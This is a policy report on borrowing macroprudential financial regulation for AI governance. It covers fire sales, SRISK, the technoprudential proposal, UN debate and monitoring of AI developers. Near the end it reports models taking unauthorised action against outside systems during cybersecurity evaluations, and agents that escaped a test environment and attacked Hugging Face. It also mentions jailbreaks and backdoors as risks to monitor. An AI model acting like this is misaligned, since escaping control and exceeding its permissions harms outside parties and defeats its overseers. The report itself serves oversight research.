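# Technoprudential regulation: using macroprudential tools from finance to manage technology risk

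## What macroprudential policy is and why finance adopted it

Technoprudential regulation is the proposal that governments manage the risks of powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), the way they manage risks to the financial system as a whole. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman coined "technoprudentialism" in 2023. They modeled the word on "macroprudential", which central bankers use to describe policy that protects the whole financial system rather than any one bank. This section explains how macroprudential policy works in finance, to help readers judge how well the idea carries over to technology.

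Prudential rules govern how safely a financial firm operates, such as how much of its lending is funded with its owners' money and how much cash it can raise at short notice. Microprudential regulation uses these rules to keep individual firms safe, while macroprudential regulation uses many of the same rules to keep the whole financial system stable, including against risks that no single firm sees or pays for.

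Those risks are called systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one part of a system spreads or strikes many parts at once, disrupting the whole system and those who depend on it. In *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (2016), the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, a bank owned by central banks) define systemic risk in finance as widespread disruption to financial services that can seriously harm the real economy, where people produce and buy everything else. A bank failure that wipes out the bank's shareholders is therefore not systemic if other banks keep lending and payments still go through.

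Systemic crises are rare but very expensive. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) cites a database in which the typical OECD country spends one year in 43 in a systemic crisis. *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003) cites studies in which the lost output easily reaches double digits as a percentage of GDP.

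### Why safe banks can make an unsafe system

The case for a separate macroprudential policy rests on arithmetic. Suppose five identical banks each own 100 bonds of the same kind, worth $1 apiece, and owe $95 to depositors and other lenders. The remaining $5, or 5 percent of assets, is the bank's capital, the owners' stake that absorbs losses before any lender loses money. After bad news, each bank wants to raise this ratio to 6.25 percent. New shareholders are hard to find at such a moment, so the bank sells 20 bonds and repays debt with the proceeds. The table compares one bank doing this alone with all five doing it at once, assuming the combined sales push the price down by 3 percent. The figures are illustrative.

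| For each selling bank | Before | One bank sells | All five sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond price | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.97 |
| Bonds held | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Assets | $100.00 | $80.00 | $77.60 |
| Debt | $95.00 | $75.00 | $75.60 |
| Capital | $5.00 | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| Capital as a share of assets | 5% | 6.25% | 2.6% |

A bank that sells alone raises its capital ratio, but when all five sell, each ends up with about half the ratio it started with. The outcome is this severe because the banks owe $95 for every $100 of assets. At that level of debt, a price fall of slightly more than 1 percent cancels the whole benefit of selling, and a fall of 5 percent wipes out the capital of all five banks.

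Selling is rational for each bank, even if it expects the price to drop to $0.97 whatever it does, because keeping all 100 bonds would leave it with a capital ratio of only 2.1 percent. The selling continues after the first round. With $2 of capital, a bank that still wants a 6.25 percent ratio can hold only $32 of assets, so it has to sell well over half of its remaining bonds at a price that is already falling.

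*Externalities and Macroprudential Policy* (De Nicolò, Favara and Ratnovski, 2012) describes how a fire sale begins. A firm has to sell an asset when the natural buyers are also in trouble, so the asset sells for less than its fundamental value. The lower price reduces the capital of every other bank that holds similar assets, along with the value of what those banks can pledge as security for loans, so they have to sell too. Economists call this an externality because each seller imposes a cost on the others that it does not bear itself.

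*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes macroprudential from microprudential concerns by calling it a fallacy of composition to assume that safe parts must make a safe whole. Borio had made much the same point six years earlier. He wrote that a strict microprudentialist considers a financial system sound if and only if each institution in it is sound. A macroprudentialist rejects both halves of that claim. The soundness of every bank is not necessary, because some banks can fail without noticeable harm to the economy. It is not sufficient either, because the system's soundness also depends heavily on how banks keep themselves sound, as the five banks in the table illustrate.

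The microprudential approach treats risk as exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the bank, while the macroprudential approach treats it as partly endogenous, because banks' own reactions produce some of it. The two approaches therefore set requirements differently. Borio compares the financial system to an investor's portfolio in which the banks are the securities. A microprudential supervisor looks at the possible losses on each security and makes no allowance for the chance that they all fall together. A macroprudential supervisor first decides how large a loss on the whole portfolio is tolerable, then sets each bank's requirements according to how much that bank adds to the total.

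### Build-up over time, spread across firms

Systemic risk has a time dimension, which is how weaknesses build up over months and years, and a cross-sectional dimension, which is how risk is distributed across firms at a given moment.

Risk builds up in good times. Borio found the same pattern behind the banking crises in Latin America, the Nordic countries, Japan and East Asia in the 1980s and 1990s. Credit was easy, asset prices climbed, and lenders took the boom as a sign that lending had become safer. Some indicators of perceived risk were lowest near the peak, when, in hindsight, the danger was greatest. Borrowing drives the cycle in both directions. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) explains that rising prices increase the value of the collateral borrowers can pledge, which lets them borrow and buy more. In a bust this loop reverses,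 and everyone tries to pay down debt at once.

A single cautious bank cannot do much about this and has little reason to try. De Nicolò and colleagues call the externality strategic complementarity, meaning that the benefit of a strategy rises as more firms follow it. Competition in a boom squeezes profit margins, so banks put less effort into checking borrowers. A manager whose loans go bad looks no worse than anyone else if all the other banks' loans go bad too. Banks may even prefer to fail together, since a government that would let one bank fail will probably step in if many do. Borio asked whether anyone could reasonably expect a bank manager to accept a certain loss of market share now in the distant hope of winning it back in a slump that might never come.

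Across firms, the externality is interconnectedness. A bank can examine the firms it lends to, but it cannot control whom those firms have lent to. Dense links between banks spread small losses thinly enough to be harmless, but they make large losses worse by carrying the damage to more firms. Governments hesitate to let the most connected institutions fail. Creditors know this and lend to them more cheaply, which gives other firms a reason to become too important to fail as well. Cecchetti and colleagues also include critical services with very few suppliers, such as card payments, where the Visa and Mastercard networks have few substitutes.

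The crises that did lasting harm came mostly from common exposures, when many institutions had bet on the same thing. Borio thought that people gave too much weight to the usual picture of a row of dominoes, in which one bank's failure brings down its creditors, then their creditors. Failures such as that of the British bank Barings could in principle have spread in this way. The five banks in the example owe each other nothing, but they fail together because they hold the same bond. Fire sales belong to both dimensions because shared holdings build up during the boom, and falling prices spread losses from firm to firm when it ends.

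### What 2008 showed

Under the international bank standards in force before 2008, supervisors assessed banks largely one by one. The crisis that began in American mortgages in 2007 and spread worldwide in 2008 showed that this approach misses risks that banks share. Mortgage lenders had bundled risky loans into structured credit, securities that divide the income from a pool of loans into layers, with the junior layers taking losses first. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, banks kept the most senior and the most junior layers, where risk modelling was extremely poor, and nobody had an overview of the whole market. A supervisor who examined one bank's holdings could not have told how many other banks held the same assets.

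The American insurer AIG illustrates the other dimension. It had become deeply connected to the rest of the financial system, but Cecchetti and colleagues recount that even the firms that had contracts with it could not see most of its exposures. When AIG ran into difficulty, those firms rushed to close their positions.

Microprudential rules could also make matters worse. Capital is costly to raise in a downturn, so a bank that has taken losses and must meet a fixed capital ratio may prefer to shrink, as the banks in the example did. De Nicolò and colleagues note that many banks shrinking at once can cause a credit crunch, a general cutback in lending. They also point out that microprudential and macroprudential policy can conflict. In a recession, a microprudential supervisor wants banks to hold more capital because more borrowers are defaulting, while a macroprudential one wants to lower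 requirements so that banks keep lending.

*A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* (Hanson, Kashyap and Stein, 2011) reports that after the crisis many observers thought the old framework had been deficient because it was largely microprudential. Hanson and colleagues described the question for supervisors as what their "field of vision" should be. The wider, macroprudential view predated the crisis. Borio's paper came out five years before the crash, and Korea and Hong Kong were among the emerging economies that pioneered macroprudential tools, according to the IMF (2016). Some national supervisors, especially in the United States, had resisted the idea until the crash.

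A macroprudential supervisor might still have failed to stop the crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann think the decisive role of those mortgage securities was practically impossible to spot beforehand, though obvious afterwards, because a supervisor faces an enormous number of warning signs, most of them false. If they are right, the stronger argument for macroprudential policy is that it makes the financial system more resilient, since a system with more capital and less short-term debt survives more of the shocks that nobody predicted.

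The record since then is mixed. A decade after the crisis, the BIS judged in *Moving forward with macroprudential frameworks* that the new measures had made the financial system more resilient and had moderated credit growth, but had not always prevented imbalances from building up. Kress and Zhang (2024) are harsher, arguing that the main post-2008 tools are "just supersized versions" of microprudential ones, and that the panic after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 showed that regulators still overlook the connections between banks.

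De Nicolò and colleagues had already partly answered this complaint. They accept that most of the instruments are old, but they call an instrument macroprudential if regulators set it according to the behaviour of all banks together, or a bank's position in the system, and not just the bank's own condition. Extra capital for the most connected banks counts as macroprudential by this definition, but a higher minimum for every bank, however large, does not if it is set without regard to the rest of the system. So Kress and Zhang have a point about part of the toolkit, and not every rule written after 2008 should be counted as macroprudential.

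### The bodies and the tools

This report refers often to five bodies. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international standards for banks, including Basel III, which national authorities put into law after the crisis. Through the FSB, which the G20 group of large economies created in 2009, finance ministries, central banks and regulators assess global financial risks and coordinate on them. The IMF examines its member countries' economies and financial systems and advises them on macroprudential policy. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, chaired by the Treasury secretary, brings together the federal financial regulators and can designate a firm as systemically important. The European Systemic Risk Board does the corresponding work for the European Union, mainly by issuing warnings and recommendations.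 Authorities that receive a recommendation must follow it or explain why they have not.

These tools work only if officials are willing to use them in good times, and the IMF-FSB-BIS paper explains why they often aren't. Tightening the rules in a boom has immediate costs, while the benefit is avoiding a crisis that may never come, so officials tend not to act. Many countries have responded by giving one body a clear mandate for financial stability, often with the central bank in a leading role because of its expertise and independence.

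The tools still apply mostly to banks. In December 2025, Cecchetti and colleagues described the European framework for other financial firms as still under development. De Nicolò and colleagues found that no single tool was enough, but they gave extra capital the central role because it helps address each of the externalities above. The table lists the main tools and the problem each addresses.

| Tool | Problem it addresses |
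|---|---|
| Early-warning indicators, such as credit growth and house prices | Weakness that builds up across the system while each firm looks healthy |
| Countercyclical buffer (extra capital that authorities raise in booms and release in downturns) | Excessive lending in booms and credit crunches in busts |
| Caps on loans relative to a property's value or a borrower's income | Falling lending standards and overstretched households |
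| Liquidity and stable-funding requirements | Short-term funding that dries up and forces fire sales |
| Capital surcharges for systemically important banks | The damage their failure would do to others, and the rewards of being too big to fail |
| Limits on large exposures between firms | Losses that pass from one firm to its creditors |
| System-wide stress tests | Uncertainty about whether banks could all keep lending through a severe shock |
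| Resolution plans (plans for winding up a failing firm) | Disorderly failures and the bailouts that governments use to avoid them |
| Lender of last resort (a central bank that lends in a panic) | Runs on institutions that are solvent but short of cash |

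## The technoprudential proposal and its precursors

The technoprudential proposal comes from Bremmer and Suleyman's *The AI Power Paradox*, an essay in the August 2023 *Foreign Affairs*. Bremmer is the founder and president of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. Suleyman was then chief executive of Inflection AI, an AI developer he had co-founded, so he was proposing rules for companies like his own.

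Bremmer and Suleyman argue that AI becomes harder to govern as it improves. By their account, the computing power used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. Open-source teams, who publish models for anyone to download, had matched OpenAI's GPT-3 within three years, using models less than one-sixtieth its size. A handful of companies decided what the technology could do and who could use it. The United States and China each feared the other's lead more than any danger from the technology, so neither was likely to slow down. Bremmer and Suleyman concluded that governments could not control AI by negotiating rules among themselves, and that a new framework had to include the companies.

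### The mandate

Bremmer and Suleyman define technoprudentialism as a mandate to identify and reduce risks to global stability without choking off innovation. They liken it to the macroprudential role of the FSB, the BIS and the IMF, which look for risks to global financial stability while trying not to hold back economic growth.

Bremmer's consultancy issued short briefs on the idea the same month. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) adds that the aim is to deal with systemic risks before they materialise. It also claims that macroprudential governance operates largely above politics and geopolitics because everyone recognises how important it is as a public good, and that technoprudential governance would do the same for AI. This understates the role of politics in financial regulation, where officials are reluctant to tighten the rules in a boom for political reasons. The claim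 is even harder to believe of AI, since the essay itself describes Washington and Beijing as locked in a zero-sum contest over it.

The mandate also changes what the policy protects. Systemic risk has a fairly definite meaning in finance, but Bremmer and Suleyman want to protect "geopolitical stability", which they do not define. Their list of dangers includes misinformation, mass unemployment, engineered pathogens, accidental war and AI that escapes human control. Some of these could spread or strike many places at once. Others, such as a government's use of AI to watch its own citizens, are grave harms but not especially systemic in the central banker's sense.

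### Five principles

Bremmer and Suleyman want any framework for governing AI to be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted.

The case for precaution is that excessive restraint would forfeit AI's benefits, whereas excessive freedom could cause irreversible harms of unknown size. Under this approach, regulators would try to prevent harm and not just clean up afterwards, and developers and owners would have to prove that a system is safe "above some reasonable threshold". A second argument for acting early is that AI could weaken some democracies so much that they find it harder to pass regulations at all.

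Governance has to be agile because technology changes faster than public institutions do. Their example is the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft at the time. They expected it to apply in full only from 2026, and models to have advanced beyond recognition by then.

By "inclusive", Bremmer and Suleyman mean mainly that AI companies should attend international summits and sign the resulting agreements, because, they argue, governments neither understand nor control AI. Scientists, trade unions and civil society groups would take part too. They think earlier technology regulation went badly because governments gave companies too much leeway and then reacted harshly to the excesses. Suleyman's position matters most for this principle, since it would let companies like his help write their own rules. However, he and Bremmer also warn against regulatory capture, reserve a final veto for states,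 and call voluntary safety pledges no substitute for binding law, although Inflection AI had signed such pledges a month before the essay was published.

Impermeability is the most demanding of the five. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that AI safety depends on the weakest participant, because a "breakout" model from one careless country or company could do damage everywhere. By contrast, each country's emissions cuts help to limit climate change even if others do nothing. They conclude that the AI regime must cover the whole world and the whole supply chain, from chip production to final use. It should also be easy to join and hard to leave.

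Finally, governance should be targeted because AI is a general-purpose technology and no single tool suits all its risks. Regulators might intervene in data collection in one case and in the sale of advanced chips in another, and they might use voluntary guidance for some uses and strict enforcement for others. To choose well, they would need a regularly updated classification of AI's possible effects and an audit system with direct access to the most important models.

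None of these principles is specific to macroprudential policy. Precaution is better known from environmental policy, and impermeability resembles efforts to stop the spread of weapons. Both fit poorly with macroprudential thinking, which accepts that some banks will fail and tries to keep the financial system working when they do. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves separated the principles from the analogy a few months later. Their article for the IMF's magazine, *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), restates all five but omits the word "technoprudential" and the institutions meant to put it into practice.

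### Three regimes, one of them from finance

Those institutions form three overlapping regimes. The table uses the names in Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023).

| Regime | Model | Task | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments | Evaluate the state of AI, its risks and possible policies in regular reports | Governments cannot make good policy without an accurate picture of the technology and its possible harms |
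| Arms-control-style regime | Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union | Monitor and verify the main inputs to AI, especially advanced chips and data centres | The major powers need a way to contain an all-out race and to stop dangerous systems from spreading |
| Geotechnology Stability Board | Financial Stability Board | Assess systemic vulnerabilities, coordinate authorities and respond to crises | AI will almost certainly spread, and criminals and other rogue actors could use it as a weapon |

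Only the board comes from macroprudential policy. Technoprudentialism as a whole borrows from climate science to establish the facts, from arms control to manage rivalry between states, and from finance to handle disruption. Bremmer blurred these distinctions in a summary for GZERO Media, which he also founded, when he described technoprudentialism as governing AI "much in the same way that we govern global finance".

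Bremmer and Suleyman's arms-control regime applies the Cold War model mainly to hardware, which inspectors can count. They criticise people who treat nuclear arms control as the template for AI, because private companies control AI and it is far easier to copy than a warhead. They also concede that controls on chips do little once a developer has trained a model, since running it takes far fewer chips than training it. The arms-control regime could therefore slow the creation of new systems, but the board would be largely responsible for managing the spread of finished ones.

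### What the board would do

Bremmer and Suleyman and the accompanying Eurasia Group brief give the Geotechnology Stability Board these functions:

- pool expertise and resources from national regulators and international standard-setters, and use them to assess systemic vulnerabilities;
- coordinate what national and international authorities do about those vulnerabilities;
- prevent AI-related crises or respond to them, so that they are less likely to spread;
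- deal directly with the largest technology companies, and stop them from moving to lightly regulated countries or hiding behind their legal domicile;
- take responsibility for open-source AI, including the removal of extremely dangerous models from the internet.

The first three closely follow the FSB's job. The fourth is based on a comparison between large technology companies and systemically important banks. Those banks have to hold extra capital, but the essay attaches no extra safety requirement to systemically important technology companies. Instead, they would get "a single, direct line" to a global body, which its authors expect to make enforcement and crisis management more effective.

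The fifth function has no counterpart at the FSB. If someone uploads an extremely dangerous model, Bremmer and Suleyman want the board to have clear authority to take it down or to direct national authorities to do so. They accept that "some level of online censorship will be necessary". The FSB's decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations, according to its *Promoting Global Financial Stability* (2024).

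A takedown order might also come too late. The essay recounts that Meta's language model Llama-1 leaked online within days of its release in 2023, and argues that AI models, once released, "can and will be everywhere". If so, the board could make a file harder to find by having it removed from the main hosting sites, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. The power would be most useful in the first hours after a release, and the board could act that fast only if it had decided beforehand what counted as extremely dangerous.

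### What the authors left open

The essay contains no such definition. It has similar gaps wherever the board would need something specific to act on.

Bremmer and Suleyman don't say what the board should measure to detect growing danger, or what level would require it to act. A central bank worried about a boom, by contrast, can look at credit growth and house prices. Bremmer and Suleyman also don't define the "reasonable threshold" of safety that developers must prove they meet, or give criteria for deciding which companies are systemically important.

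The board's legal powers are equally unclear. It would have "authority rooted in government support", but Bremmer and Suleyman do not explain whether that means a treaty, national laws or an informal agreement. The legal basis matters because they reserve a veto for states. If a government could use its veto to protect a dangerous model hosted on its territory, the regime would have the kind of gap that the impermeability principle forbids. If it could not, the board would hold a power over governments that the FSB has never had. Bremmer and Suleyman also do not say who would pay for the board, how many staff it would need or how members would vote.

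Bremmer and Suleyman argue that nobody can fully specify AI governance at the outset because the technology's development is unpredictable. That is a fair reason for not fixing a danger threshold in 2023, but a poor one for leaving out the budget and the legal basis, which depend much less on what the next model can do. A magazine essay need not be as detailed as a charter, and they do mention licensing, safety testing and product registration as further measures that AI would need. But they propose nothing that works like a capital buffer, the central tool of macroprudential policy, which later authors had to design.

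### Earlier proposals for an FSB of technology

A fuller design for such a board already existed, though it targeted digital platforms more than AI. It came from Robert Fay, who had held senior posts at the Bank of Canada before joining the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In *Global tech could be regulated like global banks* (2019), an article for The Irish Times, he compared companies such as Google and Facebook with the few global banks that dominated finance before the 2008 crisis. Both groups were very large, lightly regulated, active across borders and opaque to outsiders. Fay proposed a Digital Stability Board that would have a mandate from world leaders and be open to any willing country or organisation. He thought that misuse of the data held by platforms could make the damage of the financial crisis "pale in comparison", but he gave no estimate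 in the article to support this.

Fay and Medhora (2021), in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*, turned the suggestion into an institutional plan addressed to the G20, drawing on the FSB's history. Before 2008, its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, was responsible for assessing risks to financial stability. They describe the Forum as a "talk shop" with few members, whose recommendations no country had to act on. During the crisis the G20 replaced it with the FSB, which had a broader mandate, a stronger structure and a larger secretariat. Fay and Medhora stress that the FSB pushed through a vast programme of reform without a treaty and against powerful vested interests.

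Their Digital Stability Board would have a plenary that met at least once a year, set objectives for working groups and reported to the G20. It would coordinate standards for data, AI and social media, and check whether countries and companies applied them. Platforms would undergo peer review. The board would also assess vulnerabilities in the digital economy, try out new forms of regulation on a small scale and pass its findings to other organisations. The assessments would require access to the platforms' data and algorithms. Fay and Medhora expected the companies to resist this, but argued that it was no different in principle from the access financial regulators already had. They suggested starting with a working group on technical standards, and imagined an annual report on digital risks, similar to the reports the BIS and the IMF publish.

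This plan is more concrete than the Geotechnology Stability Board and more modest. Fay and Medhora wanted to let countries vary their rules to suit their values and cultures, whereas Bremmer and Suleyman wanted no gaps anywhere. Fay and Medhora also gave their board no power to remove anything from the internet. It would have spent most of its time harmonising standards. Only its assessment of vulnerabilities resembles macroprudential policy, and even there they did not explain how trouble at one platform would spread to others. They mainly took from finance a form of organisation in which national authorities coordinate without a treaty because their leaders have told them to. The G20 leaders gave that instruction during a financial crisis. Fay and Medhora hoped that the recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic would provide a similar opportunity, but the pandemic had made people more dependent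 on digital platforms without discrediting the companies that ran them.

In 2021 a group of 25 companies also asked the G7 to create a Data and Technology Forum modelled on the FSB, as Venkataramakrishnan reported in the Financial Times article *Mastercard, SoftBank and others call on G7 to create tech group*. The group included IBM, Visa, Toyota and GlaxoSmithKline. The forum would recommend ways to coordinate technology policy but would not propose firm regulations. It would start with cooperation on cyber security, the alignment of AI frameworks and the movement of data between countries. Michael Froman of Mastercard argued that the world urgently needed such a forum "to prevent fragmentation". Diverging national rules are expensive for a company that sells in dozens of countries, so the firms had a commercial reason to want a coordinating body whether or not technology posed a systemic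 risk. Proposals that invoke the FSB therefore range from a forum that would make business easier for multinationals to a global authority with the power to censor.

Bremmer and Suleyman mention none of these proposals in their essay.

### The UN's "techno-prudential model"

The idea reached the United Nations within months. In October 2023 the UN formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its members included Bremmer, whom GZERO Media later described as one of its rapporteurs (*The UN unveils plan for AI*). In its interim report that December, the body suggested that a "techno-prudential model", like the macroprudential rules that make banking more resilient, might help protect global stability from AI risks (UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body, 2023). It added that any such model must rest on human rights principles, a condition that Bremmer and Suleyman had not set.

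This was a light endorsement, because the phrase appears as an example in a passage on monitoring risks and coordinating emergency responses, and the Advisory Body declined to propose any single model for governing AI. It named the FSB as one of several institutions with useful lessons, alongside the bodies that oversee nuclear energy, aviation and shipping, but thought copying any of them exactly would be unsuitable. It also suggested a shared emergency capacity that would include "off-switches", which it thought would take about three years to set up. The members served in a personal capacity and the report represented a majority view, so the passage does not show that any government supported the idea.

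The US government opposed the proposals for new international processes, panels and funds, calling them premature in its comments on the interim report. It argued that the risks of AI depend on how people use it, so existing institutions with expertise in particular fields, such as food or weather, were better placed to deal with them. This objection challenges the basis of the technoprudential idea, because macroprudential policy exists to catch the risks that supervisors miss when each looks only at its own part of the system. The US government also challenged the first of Bremmer and Suleyman's regimes. It argued that the IPCC succeeded because climate scientists already had a good deal of evidence and agreement to work from. AI researchers disagreed even about what kind of evidence should count, so a panel would report the intuitions of whichever experts the UN had picked.

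The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), still recommended the scientific panel, along with six other measures: a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network to build expertise, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office within the UN Secretariat. None of the seven recommendations uses the term "techno-prudential" or calls for a stability board. The closest is the policy dialogue, where governments could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

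The Advisory Body considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it for the time being. Commenters on the interim report had argued that monitoring, enforcement and emergency response would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for building institutions to carry them out. The final report deferred these "harder" functions in case the risks of AI became more acute.

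## Monitoring the build-up of systemic risk

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted their Geotechnology Stability Board to assess systemic vulnerabilities, but they did not say what it should measure. Financial authorities have worked on that problem for decades, and they rely on reports that firms have to file, maps of who is exposed to whom, and measures based on market prices. Early versions of the reports and maps exist for AI, but there is no equivalent of the price-based measures.

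### How supervisors watch the financial system

Banks send their supervisors figures on loans, funding and capital every quarter, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They use standard forms, so supervisors can add up the figures across banks. After AIG's hidden derivatives contracts caused major damage in 2008, regulators also made firms report their derivatives trades to central databases. In the United States, large investment managers publish most of their shareholdings each quarter.

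Supervisors use these reports to draw exposure maps. The simplest is a grid with lenders down the side and borrowers along the top, which shows where a loss would land next. Cecchetti and colleagues contrast two basic patterns. In a chain, one default hurts every firm further along and the losses accumulate. In a hub-and-spoke pattern, the smaller firms may not deal with one another, but all come under stress if the hub does. A grid of loans would not show that the five banks in the earlier fire-sale example all held the same bond, so supervisors also have to compare what firms own.

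Reports arrive weeks after the quarter ends, while share prices change all day. Economists have therefore built measures of systemic risk from prices, and one of the best known is SRISK, which Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed. It estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in the stock market:

SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × (1 − L) × E

Here D is the bank's debt, E is the market value of its shares, and k is the ratio of equity to assets it should have. L is the fraction of its share value it can expect to lose in the crisis.

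A bank with debt of 900 and equity of 100 has equity equal to 10 percent of its assets, above a required ratio of 8 percent. If a crisis destroys 40 percent of the equity, the bank has equity of 60 and assets of 960. It needs equity of 76.8, which is 8 percent of 960, so it is 16.8 short. The formula gives the same answer: 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 0.60 × 100 = 72 − 55.2 = 16.8.

The uncertain term is L, which analysts estimate from how strongly the bank's shares have moved with the market in the past. The result depends heavily on this estimate. If the expected loss were 20 percent, the same bank would have a surplus of 1.6, and if it were 50 percent, the shortfall would be 26. For a system-wide figure, Brownlees and Engle add up the shortfalls and ignore the surpluses, because a healthy bank is unlikely to give its spare capital to a failing rival in a crisis.

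There is some evidence that SRISK gives useful warnings. In *SRISK* (2017), Brownlees and Engle report that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were among the top contributors to systemic risk as early as the first quarter of 2005. They also found that total SRISK across firms gave early signals of weakness in the real economy. But they developed the measure after the 2008 crisis, and a good ranking in 2005 is better evidence that it can identify fragile firms than that it can predict when they will fail.

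Idier, Lamé and Mésonnier (2014), however, in *How Useful Is the Marginal Expected Shortfall for the Measurement of Systemic Exposure?*, tested a close relative of L on 65 large American banks and found that an ordinary capital ratio better predicted which of them would lose most in the crisis. Market-based measures also share the weakness that Borio found in other indicators during booms. High share prices raise E and calm markets lower L, so SRISK can be low just as risk is building. Authorities therefore also watch slower indicators, such as how far the ratio of credit to GDP has risen above its long-run trend. SRISK seems more useful for deciding which banks to worry about than for deciding when to worry about them.

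### Incident reports and what they miss

The nearest AI counterpart to a bank's regulatory return is the incident report, which a company files after something goes wrong. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing reporting duties as narrow and fragmented.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems report serious incidents to national authorities, while providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" report them to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports, and the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of frontier developers. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and they don't require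 public disclosure. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones.

Researchers fall back on public databases of news stories, which tend to over-represent dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or diffuse harm. The totals are also hard to interpret. They can rise because people report more incidents, more people use AI, or each use has become more dangerous, and only the last means the technology is getting worse.

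A single company's disclosure can change an estimate of AI incidents more than any real change in how chatbots behave. Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied American users who had turned to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know how often the chatbots had encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. For 2024, the AI Incident Database contained two matching entries, each about one person. For 2025, it contained 12, and the estimated number of cases rose to between 10,014 and 110,025. Only six of the 12 entries concerned individuals, so most of the estimated cases must come from entries that cover many conversations at once, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

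One sensible way to read poor data on harm comes from epidemiology. The analyst first defines who is at risk, from what and over what period, then estimates the trends in harm and in use separately. If recorded harm doubles while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third, and the problem counts as "mitigating" even though there are more victims. If use and harm per use both rise, it is "escalating". If the data cannot support even a rough estimate, the analyst has to call the question unclassifiable. The method does not improve the data.

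Even under better laws, incident reports would describe only damage or danger that has already surfaced. A bank's quarterly return, by contrast, includes risky loans that borrowers are still repaying. To spot a build-up of risk in AI, an authority would need similar routine information about what companies have in common, collected while everything is still working.

### How one fault could reach many firms

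Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests monitoring six channels that could link AI developers the way loans and shared holdings link banks. The table adds an illustration of how trouble might pass through each.

| Channel | How trouble might spread |
|---|---|
| Shared base architectures and model checkpoints | Every product built on a flawed model inherits the flaw |
| Overlapping training data | Corrupted data teaches several models the same error |
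| Common computing and cloud providers | One outage or break-in affects several developers at once |
| Shared tests and frameworks for running AI agents | The same blind spot lets the same danger through at each developer |
| Common third-party tools | A bad update reaches everyone who installs it |
| Staff who move between companies | Mistaken practices travel with the people who learned them |

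The third-party channel has already produced a large-scale failure, though AI was not the cause. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that disabled millions of Windows devices, and Cecchetti and colleagues note that each one needed manual repair. Companies were affected because they shared a supplier, whether or not they did business with one another.

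Mehta wants a central body to raise an alarm when the same problem appears at several developers, a pattern no single developer could see on its own. One trigger would be a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that works against the same kind of system at two or more developers within a reporting period. Another would be several developers crossing a dangerous-capability threshold at about the same time.

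Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that in 2026, cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute each led to models taking unauthorised action against outside systems. A body that received reports from all four organisations could have compared them as they came in and checked whether the tests shared a weakness.

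However, the trigger of two developers may be too sensitive. Mehta himself worries that jailbreaks carry over easily between similar systems. If he is right, the alarm would go off often, and officials would face the problem that Danielsson and Uthemann identified in finance, where most warning signs are false.

### From finders to defenders

Mehta proposes a pipeline to address the reporting gap, adapted from an earlier proposal by the Federation of American Scientists. He starts from the premise that discovering a risk does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. He ran no experiments to test the pipeline.

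It covers AI systems that developers use internally, for research, testing and their own production work. Developers often use their most capable models in-house before they release them, and most regulation takes effect only at release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which suggests that internal systems are the right ones to monitor.

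The first group in the pipeline, the finders, consists of the developers' own evaluation teams, outside testers under contract, independent researchers and government evaluators. They would file standard reports on capabilities that could be used to cause harm, signs that a system is escaping control, security breaches such as model theft, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors. Each report would describe the evidence, where the company uses the system and the state of its security. It would also give three numerical risk scores, which Mehta uses to set safety requirements as well. Companies would not have to hand over model weights or trade secrets.

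A government coordinator would receive the reports, rank them by severity and look for patterns across developers. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collect the reports and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation do the technical work. Neither can currently force a company to report, so he proposes starting with a voluntary pilot.

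The coordinator would pass each case to one of four groups of defenders, which would handle cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and model theft or sabotage. Each group would agree in advance on its first steps, such as disconnecting a system from the network or revoking access. The groups would include government and outside experts as well as developers' staff, who would step aside from cases involving their own employer.

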